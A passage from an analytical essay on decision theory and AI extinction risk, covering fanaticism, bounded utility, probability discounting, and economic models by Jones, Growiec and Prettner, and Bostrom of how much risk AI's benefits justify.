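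There are only three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts every trade, and so accepts fanaticism about years of life. A timid person eventually refuses a trade because no increase in the reward, however large, would make up for the slightly lower probability. Or someone can have intransitive preferences and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Such a person might pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the original ticket back, ending up where they started with less money. Beckstead and Thomas don't rule this response out, but they are not inclined to accept it.

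The same problem arises without the devil. Suppose companies can keep releasing new AI systems, each of which would make humanity's future ten times as good but has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. If value is unbounded, every release is worth the risk. Humanity's chance of surviving falls below half after about 700 releases and to one in 22,000 after 10,000 releases.

Recklessness about losses leads to extreme caution instead. If extinction would mean losing 10⁵⁸ lives, removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth 10⁴⁶ lives, so we should be willing to let billions of people die to remove it. As with the risk cut-off, unbounded stakes favour caution if the enormous number is what we could lose and acceleration if it is what we could gain.

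### What a ceiling costs

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that utility is bounded. A person close to the bound has almost nothing to gain from another trade, so even a tiny extra risk is not worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe of many goods. Some people might get bored after a few thousand years of life, but saving a life does not seem to become less important because someone has already saved many others.

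They support this with another chain of gambles, which starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In the first change, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This looks much better, since a win nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one, while the chance of a fault stays at 1%. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the fault occurs. Somebody who still prefers the original raffle, because they won't give up 0.1 percentage points of probability for any number of lives, has to say which of the thousand changes made things worse.

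A ceiling also makes people extremely cautious when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already close to the most a person's life can be worth. One coin toss gives the person those ten billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no value, so the person should choose the first toss to avoid the risk of a second hour of misery.

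If there is also a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the result is more disturbing. Once enough people are suffering, adding many more makes the outcome hardly any worse, so a small benefit if a coin lands tails could justify the risk of adding them if it lands heads.

With a ceiling on value, how good an act is can also depend on things it has nothing to do with, such as whether aliens are happy or, in Wilkinson's version, what happened in ancient Egypt. A ceiling doesn't even prevent people from betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with good historical records, which a few conspiracy theorists claim are forgeries that hide a terrible past. If the records are right, the world is already near the ceiling, so benefiting everyone alive would add almost nothing. If they are forgeries, there is plenty of room for improvement. An act that helps a few people only if the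 conspiracy theory is true could then be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false.

None of this shows that utility is unbounded. An individual's concern for their own future may well have a limit, and a person can reasonably refuse the devil's 700th trade. The objections are stronger against a government or a moral theory that must count the interests of very many people.

### What unbounded value costs

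Reckless people face a different problem, which mathematicians have known about for centuries. In the St Petersburg gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit, although every possible prize is finite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize that it can produce. Someone who has just won, whatever they have won, should wish they could hand it back and play again. It is hard to see how a gamble can be better than every one of its own outcomes.

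This problem also arises without expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless person, using prizes large enough that a half chance of the second prize is better than the first for certain, a quarter chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. People with bounded utility never face this problem.

A reckless person would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward. The same chance of an infinite reward must be at least as good, so they should give up any finite good for that too. Someone who says that the future has unbounded value therefore can't easily dismiss Leben's wager because infinity is not a real number. They need another reason to dismiss infinite outcomes, such as an argument that these are equally likely whatever people do.

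### Ignoring very small chances

Many people would prefer to leave value unbounded and ignore probabilities below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of about one in 100,000, and Émile Borel one in a million. Monton sets his at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion.

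Whether an outcome falls below a threshold depends on how finely people describe it. A 10% chance that AI causes extinction in the next hundred years averages less than three in a million per day, which is below Condorcet's threshold, and about one in nine million per hour, which is below Borel's. People shouldn't be able to dismiss the danger by considering each hour separately.

Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a better version, tail discounting. It groups outcomes by how good they are and, except to break ties, ignores only the very best and the very worst if their combined probability is below the threshold. Extinction from AI would then count at its full 10% probability, however many possible ways and dates it is divided into.

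But tail discounting still has strange results near the threshold. A chance just below the threshold of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of improving one life, even if the two chances differ by a trillionth of a per cent. Tail discounting also still lets people pursue long shots slightly above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, any certain good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, and preferring that chance is hardly more sensible than preferring a 0.00001 chance.

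Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, raises a problem for anyone who uses discounting to decide how many people to save. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one, and a single rescue boat can head for only one of them. It will certainly reach the small island, but the sea around the large island is calm enough only a third of the time. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island. Each of the five people then has a one in five chance of being on the small island. If the boat goes there, each has a 3/15 chance of being saved. If it goes to the large island, each has a chance of

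4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15.

Going to the large island is better for every one of them. It shouldn't matter who in particular is saved, so going there is also better when the captain knows who is where.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance of survival whenever p × m is greater than n. If p is one in a billion and the small island has a thousand people, the large island must have more than a trillion. Each person prefers a higher chance of survival, as even someone who ignores tiny probabilities normally would, and nobody is giving up a safe benefit for a tiny chance of a large one. A captain who ignores the tiny chance of reaching the large island is ignoring something that matters to every individual.

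This is a good argument, and it doesn't assume that people should be neutral about risk in general. But it is about rescuing people who already exist. Applied to the 8.2 billion people alive today, it doesn't lead to very fanatical conclusions. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 8.2 billion saves one of them on average, so an even smaller reduction is worth less than saving one life for certain. The argument leads to extreme conclusions only if we apply it to trillions of people who may never exist, and someone who never exists does not need rescuing, unlike a person stranded on an island.

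Kowalczyk also explains why people can be right to hesitate over particular gambles even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert reports that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. On average it would save 1.25 lives, slightly more than saving one person for certain. But multiplying by so many lives also magnifies any error in the probability. If the estimate could be wrong by one in 100 quadrillion either way, the average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so nobody knows which choice is better.

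There may be a position between always and never choosing the long shot. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a general refusal to accept such gambles conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that preferences should not be circular and that any outcome could be better or worse. He thinks the case for always accepting them needs more controversial premises, and he is sympathetic to people whose preferences are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, also holds that common sense requires something more moderate than fanaticism. Philosophers are still divided, and every option has a consequence most people would find very hard to accept.

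### Is the risk from AI tiny?

All of this may seem beside the point, because hardly anyone who fears AI thinks the chance of extinction is as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a mid-2010s post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews. People at a conference had told Matthews that work on AI safety was enormously important even if its probability of success was arbitrarily small, and he objected that nobody could tell whether this probability was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. The post argues that his doubts were reasons to be uncertain about the danger, and that deep uncertainty is very different from near certainty that nothing will happen. It adds that Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, presented it as an unsolved puzzle and never as advice.

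The reply is right about the chance of extinction. If the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is close to correct, the risk is about 3,800 times Borel's threshold of one in a million. The risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is also about one in a million, and people don't have to be fanatics to wear a seat belt for it, so they don't have to be fanatics to care about extinction.

But the claim that extinction would be astronomically bad needs further premises, and some of those might be very improbable. Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), complains that defenders of this claim often answer objections with what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. When he argues that humanity is unlikely to become permanently safe after a short period of danger, they reply, without new evidence for the figure, that even a 1% chance of such safety would make the future enormously valuable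 in expectation.

Thorstad thinks anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. That would be extremely bad, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no sensible person would change their plans because of it. He says we should respond by asking how plausible each imagined future is, rather than by inventing an equally wonderful one to balance it. He adds that most detailed claims about the distant future must be very improbable, because there are so many of them and they can't all be true. The claim he is criticising is that the risk is now 10 to 20% a century, will become tens of thousands of times lower within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or a billion years. He doubts that this whole combination deserves a probability of 1%.

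Thorstad's main target is Chappell (2025), whose *Rule high stakes in, not out* criticised Thorstad's own paper. If we are 99% confident in a model on which the future contains little value, and give 1% to one on which extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, the expected loss is still at least 10¹⁴ lives. Chappell argues that Thorstad therefore needed to show that the probability of lasting safety was minute, not just that it was low or that the arguments for lasting safety were inconclusive. Chappell allows an exception if some equally credible model has the opposite result and cancels the gain.

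In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the 1% was only an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable. He also thought that lasting safety was vastly more credible than a time of carols. He dismisses Pascal's mugger as Thorstad dismisses the carols, by giving the promise an extremely low probability. So they agree about the method more than it appears, and mainly disagree about how likely lasting safety is.

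Chappell's argument seems somewhat stronger here. The time of carols is one very specific story with nothing to make it happen, whereas lasting safety covers many possible histories, and people have at least described what might bring it about, such as a superintelligence that protects humanity from other threats. But Thorstad is right that describing a possible cause does not yet give a reason to choose a probability of 1% rather than one in a million. With numbers like 10¹⁶, that choice changes the answer by almost 100 trillion lives.

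A commenter on Chappell's post tested whether believing in a very long future requires absurd confidence about later centuries. Surely nobody can know that the risk in the hundredth century will be less than one in a quintillion. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because the risk doesn't have to fall nearly so fast. Suppose it is one half in the first century, one third in the second, one quarter in the third, and so on, reaching one in 101 in the hundredth. The probability that humanity survives N centuries is then 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of centuries it survives is

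1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …,

which grows without limit. So quite modest assumptions about the risk can make the expected length of the future infinite.

But the sum grows very slowly. The first ten million centuries, Bostrom's billion years, contribute only about 16. Almost all of the infinite expectation comes from times so remote that the Earth will be long gone. As with the St Petersburg gamble, we can infer very little from an infinite average about what is likely to happen. For the next billion years to be astronomically valuable, the risk has to fall much faster than in this example, and Thorstad wants people to defend the claim that it will.

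Thorstad also points out that the gambit gets more expensive each time someone uses it. A person might give 1% to lasting safety, 1% to an enormous population, and 1% to fanaticism being the correct view of tiny probabilities. Thorstad notes that Bentham's Bulldog did argue that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like fanatics. If eight such claims are independent and all of them have to be true, the probability is

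0.01⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶,

which is below even Monton's threshold. Multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, it comes to one life. This doesn't refute anyone who needs only one or two of these claims, but it does mean that "there's still a 1% chance" can't be the answer to every objection.

Someone who worries only about people now alive doesn't need the argument from unbounded stakes, since even a 0.38% chance of extinction means over 31 million expected deaths.

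### The chance of making a difference

Matthews's objection was partly about the probability that a particular person or donation prevents AI from causing extinction. That can differ by a factor of billions from the probability that AI causes extinction. A commenter on *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* accepted that superhuman AI might be bad for humanity but still asked for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome.

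Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller amounts have a proportional effect, $1,000 has at least a one in 100 billion chance.

| Event or threshold | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100, according to the median superforecaster | 1 in 260 |
| $1 billion averts an existential catastrophe from AI (lower bound) | 1 in 100,000 |
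| Condorcet's threshold | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Borel's threshold | 1 in 1 million |
| One campaign volunteer swings a US presidential election | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| $1,000 averts an existential catastrophe from AI | 1 in 100 billion |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

If Borel's threshold applied to each donation, every donor could ignore the benefit of giving $1,000, even though a million such donations together would have a chance of making a difference ten times higher than the threshold. This is the same problem as the ten thousand laboratories, with a benefit in place of a risk. It also seems wrong to dismiss a donation merely because its chance of mattering is small. Few people think it irrational to volunteer for a political campaign, though a volunteer's chance of deciding the election is also tiny.

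The size of the effect still matters when people choose between good causes. If every catastrophe averted would have been an extinction, $1,000 given to AI safety saves 0.082 present lives on average, or one for about $12,200. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that bednets prevented the death of a young child for about $3,700. On these figures, a donor who counts only people now alive should buy bednets. The AI estimate is a lower bound, and if the true chance were ten times higher, AI safety would be the better choice. A donor who also counts 10¹⁶ future lives would expect the same $1,000 to save 100,000 of them, so the price of bednets would hardly affect the decision.

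Governments and the largest AI companies are in a different position from donors. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a government could halve it, the relevant probability is 5%, far above any threshold anyone has proposed, so it hardly matters whether fanaticism is true. The decision depends instead on how much the government would have to give up and whether the measure would halve the risk.

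## Economic growth as a reason to accept risk

A government that stopped the development of advanced AI might give up a great deal of economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version published in an economics journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones works out how much risk of extinction that growth could justify. He imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected utility and must decide how long to run a very productive but dangerous AI. Jones aims to identify what determines whether humanity should stop AI, and doesn't claim to settle the question.

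### When to switch the AI off

In his first model, each person's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, grows at a rate g per year while the AI runs. Each year the AI also has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × exp(gT), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−δT), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep the same consumption for ever. The planner chooses T to maximise

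exp(−δT) × N × u(c₀ × exp(gT)) ÷ ρ.

N is the constant number of people, and u(c) is the utility one person gets from a year with consumption c. Death has a utility of zero. The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which the planner gives less weight to later years, and dividing by it gives the total discounted utility over all years. N and ρ don't affect the best choice of T, because they scale the gains and losses equally.

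Suppose the planner is considering one more year. With probability δ it would cost people everything they have, so the expected loss is δ × u(c). It would also raise consumption by g × c. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue until the loss equals the gain, which happens when

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the United States today. A standard estimate values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years they might have left, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The right-hand side is the growth the AI brings per unit of risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life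 at ten times what they consume in a year.

How rich that is depends on the utility function. Economists often use one with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1. The number γ (gamma) says how quickly marginal utility falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Despite the function's name, the risk aversion comes entirely from diminishing marginal utility, and giving extra weight to bad outcomes would need a different model. The constant ū makes a year of life worth six years of consumption today, whatever γ is. If we call today's average consumption 1, this gives the following utilities.

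| Consumption | γ = 1: 6 + log c | γ = 2: 7 − 1/c | γ = 3: 6.5 − 1/(2c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times today's | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no ceiling. With γ = 2, every doubling closes half of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 7. The planner's best choices are therefore very different, even with the same 10% growth and 1% yearly risk.

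| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g ÷ δ is 5. People already value a year of life at more than five times their yearly consumption, so the planner switches the AI off immediately, whichever value of γ is correct.

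Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The formula gives an odd result when we try others.

| Yearly risk | Log utility: years and total risk | γ = 2: years and total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 0.9 years, 1.4% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% |

With log utility, a lower yearly risk leads to a higher total risk of extinction, because the planner runs the AI for so much longer. The total approaches 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. After 940 years of 10% growth, consumption would be more than 10⁴⁰ times today's, and it is hard to imagine what anyone would do with that much. With γ = 2, the total risk never rises above about 5.4%. The 33% figure therefore has more to do with log utility than with AI, and it shouldn't persuade anyone that a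 one-in-three risk is reasonable.

### Rich and poor

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so Jones expects poor people to be more willing to accept risk than rich people. With γ = 2, an American who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. The limit is 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. This result is uncomfortable for people in rich countries who want to stop AI, because they already have most of what growth can offer.

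But the model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would run the same risk for a much smaller reward. Poor countries could also become richer more safely, by catching up using technology that already exists. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the least developed countries. Closing that gap could give those countries almost as large a gain as the one for which the planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

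The formula also gives false results at low incomes. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and the formula implies that they would be no worse off dead, which is plainly false. An extra dollar does matter more to a poor person, so Jones is probably right that poor people have more reason to gamble, but we can't work out how much more from a function fitted to the average American.

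### What infinite consumption is worth

Some people expect AI to lead to a singularity, in which growth becomes so fast that consumption rises without limit. Suppose that this happens instantly, that consumption would otherwise stay where it is, and that γ = 2. Success raises utility from 6 to 7, and extinction lowers it to 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the probability of extinction is below

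1 − 6/7 = 14.3%.

Jones doesn't give this figure, but it follows from his utility function. It is the cut-off 1 − 1/B from the simple gamble, with B equal to 7/6, so infinite wealth may make life only 17% better. With γ = 3, the cut-off falls to 7.7%.

Even 14% is too high if people would also become richer without AI. Jones's second model allows for this. The planner either introduces AI for good, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never introduces it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. The risk cut-off is

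1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

Ordinary growth also moves people towards the same ceiling, but more slowly. With γ = 2 and these discount and death rates, it provides exactly half the benefit the singularity would, so the cut-off falls from 14.3% to 7.1%. The table shows Jones's other results, including those for an AI that halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity, deaths halved |
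|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 and the only benefit of AI is that it makes people richer, 10% growth would justify accepting the 3% extinction risk estimated by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but not a 10% risk.

Growth of 10% may be too optimistic, at least for the next few decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't speed up much until AI has taken over nearly all the tasks that still depend on people, which he calls weak links. These weak links may also make the danger arrive sooner, because a bad actor can do enormous damage by attacking just one, such as the financial system. If the risk came immediately but the faster growth came 20 years later, the cut-off with γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%.

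### Which γ to believe

With γ at 1 or less, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ, as much of the economic literature does. It is reasonable to reject a utility function because of what it implies about extinction, but then the function chosen in its place isn't independent evidence that people should be cautious about extinction.

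Economists also estimate γ from how people save, work and insure themselves, and many of the estimates are above 1. But none of the people studied was choosing between their present life and one with a thousand times the consumption. The function also represents the benefits of AI as more of the goods that people already buy. If AI made possible experiences that no amount of money can buy today, they might be worth much more than the function implies.

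Being unsure about γ favours taking more risk than one might expect. Suppose a planner gives 90% probability to γ being 2 and 10% to log utility. If we scale the two utilities so that an extra dollar today is worth the same under each, the cut-off for 10% growth is 9.7%, about twice the cut-off for a planner certain that γ is 2. For a singularity, the cut-off rises to 100%, so the problem of unbounded stakes returns.

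The utility assigned to extinction matters as much as γ. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which is harmless by itself because only the difference in utility between life and death affects the result. But he estimates this difference from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying, so it measures only how much a life is worth to the person living it and leaves out the end of humanity as a further loss. In the instant singularity with γ = 2, the gain is 1 and the loss is 6. If extinction is twice as bad as all the individual deaths combined, the loss is 12 and the cut-off falls from 14.3% to 7.7%. If it is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 1.6%. Jones accepts that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that agreeing with them would lower his cut-offs.

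### When AI also prevents deaths

Halving the death rate raises the cut-off much more than making consumption infinite does. With γ = 3, a singularity raises the cut-off from 1.9% to 2.6%, while halving the death rate raises it to 26.5%. Jones calls this the surprise of his model in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

The reason is that consumption has diminishing marginal utility but years of life, in this model, do not. A person can die of cancer or be killed by AI, and only the total risk matters. The planner discounts the future by 1% plus the death rate, so halving deaths lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%. Even if people became no richer, this alone would justify a risk of

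1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

Nearly all of the 26.5% therefore comes from longer lives. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. That would be an enormous medical achievement, and it isn't obvious that an AI able to speed up growth could manage it. Bostrom's case for accepting risk also relies on longer lives.

Jones's planner counts future people too, but discounts them. If AI only makes people richer, discounting them less makes the planner more careful. When Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, the cut-off for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would approach zero if he lowered the rate further. But if AI also halves deaths, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4% to 91.2%.

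This happens partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. If the death rate falls and the birth rate doesn't, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future cares mostly about the extra people. Jones replies that the point doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles how long each of them lives. A planner who doesn't discount at all would accept a 50% risk of extinction, because success would double the value of every generation.

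That is correct if the only alternative is never to have AI. But, as with Bostrom's argument about settling the galaxy, a very patient planner would lose little by waiting a century, and so has hardly any reason to accept a 91% risk to have AI now, despite having good reason to want it eventually.

### Why another model is far more cautious

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model but reach a very different conclusion. They suppose that AI takes over the most important decisions in the economy and, if its goals are good for people, raises growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, their planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. With γ = 2, the cut-off is about one in 87,000, whereas Jones's is 4.9%, even though his AI brings much slower growth.

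The difference comes almost entirely from the value of a life. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. Their results imply that consumption per person today is about 47,000 times this minimum, perhaps because they measured consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. Since the utility function is so steep near the minimum, a higher γ makes life today vastly more valuable compared with any further gain in consumption.

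| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk cut-off | Cut-off if a year of life were worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The second and fourth columns are not in the paper, but both follow from its formulas and results. At $40,000 of consumption a year, a value of 430 means that a year of life is worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. People who valued their lives this highly would hardly ever travel by car. With a more ordinary value of life and no other change, the planner would accept a risk of 16% at γ = 1.5. The 0.28% figure is therefore not good evidence that a realistic degree of risk aversion rules out AI.

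Their choice does avoid the problem that poor people's lives pose for Jones, because every life above the minimum has positive utility. A function with a single γ of 1.5 or more seems unable to describe both rich and poor lives. It either makes many poor people's lives worthless or makes an average American's life worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is harmless at first and kills everyone later, for instance because its goals can't change when people discover an unforeseen side effect. With γ = 1.5, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction, as long as this happened at least 196 years after it took over. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so this is essentially the same answer as before. It looks far less cautious because the deaths of everyone alive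 two centuries from now count as a minor loss.

They also ask how much consumption people should give up to be safe. Here they use log utility, since with a higher γ the planner would give up nearly all consumption. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. To remove a 1% risk at the start and another 1% fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

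Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year increases eightfold in seven years, so people would reach each level of wealth about seven years later. But they would start with an eighth of what they have now, which would mean severe poverty for most of the world. From results like these, Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. However, their calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

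### Paying to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, drops this assumption. He takes for granted that somebody will build advanced AI, and besides going ahead or stopping, he considers going ahead while paying to lower the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). He points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a death rate of about 0.3%, though he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

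How much people should spend also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk. The baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction, which comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that, counting only the interests of people now alive, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP, or more than $4 trillion, every year for ten years. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

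| Change to the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, counting only as many future people as there are people today nearly doubles the recommended spending. The baseline leaves future people out, so it gives a conservative estimate of how much to spend, but even on that estimate the country should spend a great deal.

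In some cases the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline it buys about three dollars' worth, but if the risk were 0.1% it would buy about 30 cents' worth. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over the rest of the century gives a risk of about 0.05% for the next decade. Under Jones's assumptions about how effectively spending reduces risk, someone who accepts that estimate should spend nothing, unless they also care about future people.

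To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest. But Jones also chose the range for each input, so the average summarises his guesses rather than measurements. He had wide freedom in choosing inputs, as two of his rough calculations show. In the paper, he multiplied a 1% risk by an effectiveness of 0.01 and the value of a life, and got 1.8% of GDP. In slides for a talk four months later, he used a 0.1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.1, and got 1.8% again.

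His argument still makes $50 million a year look very small. One per cent of American GDP would be more than 5,000 times as much. Anyone who defends spending so little has to believe that the risk is very low or that money can do almost nothing to reduce it. The argument for spending 15.8% is much weaker, because there is no evidence that anyone could usefully spend $4 trillion a year on AI safety.

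People can also trade growth for safety by delaying AI. Jones mentions this option in *The A.I. Dilemma* but doesn't model it. His second model, with γ = 2 and an AI that raises growth to 10%, gives a rough idea of when waiting is better. Suppose the risk of extinction is 4% today, just below the cut-off, and humanity could wait ten years while the economy grew at 2%. Waiting is better if safety research would bring the risk below about 2.9% in that time. But if AI would also halve the death rate, waiting ten years would be a mistake even if it eliminated the 4% risk, because too many people would die in the meantime.

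## Longer lives for people now alive as a reason to go ahead

In Jones's model, halving the death rate justified far more risk than making everyone infinitely rich. Bostrom's 2026 paper centres on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with suitable goals might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom asks how much extinction risk people now alive should accept for these benefits. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

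Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a heart patient considering surgery, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses the operation soon dies anyway. His comparison fits individuals, since everyone now alive will die if medicine doesn't improve, but it fits humanity less clearly. If nobody builds superintelligence, people now alive will die but their descendants will probably live on, so surgery is a good comparison only if we have already decided not to count later generations.

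### Forty years against 1,400

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

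(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means p must be below about 97%.

The general version uses the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₀, and after it, m₁. Remaining life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, as long as the rate stays constant. If q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, launching is better than never launching when

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

This is the same risk cut-off, 1 − 1/B, with B equal to 35 if life gets longer but no better. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the cut-off would be 67%.

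The calculation assumes that everybody gets the longer life. If only a tenth of the population did, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the cut-off would still be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives for no benefit.

It also assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that years of life have diminishing marginal utility. He therefore also uses the type of utility function that Jones uses for consumption, with γ set to 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Under this function, a life ten times as long is about 5.5 times as good.

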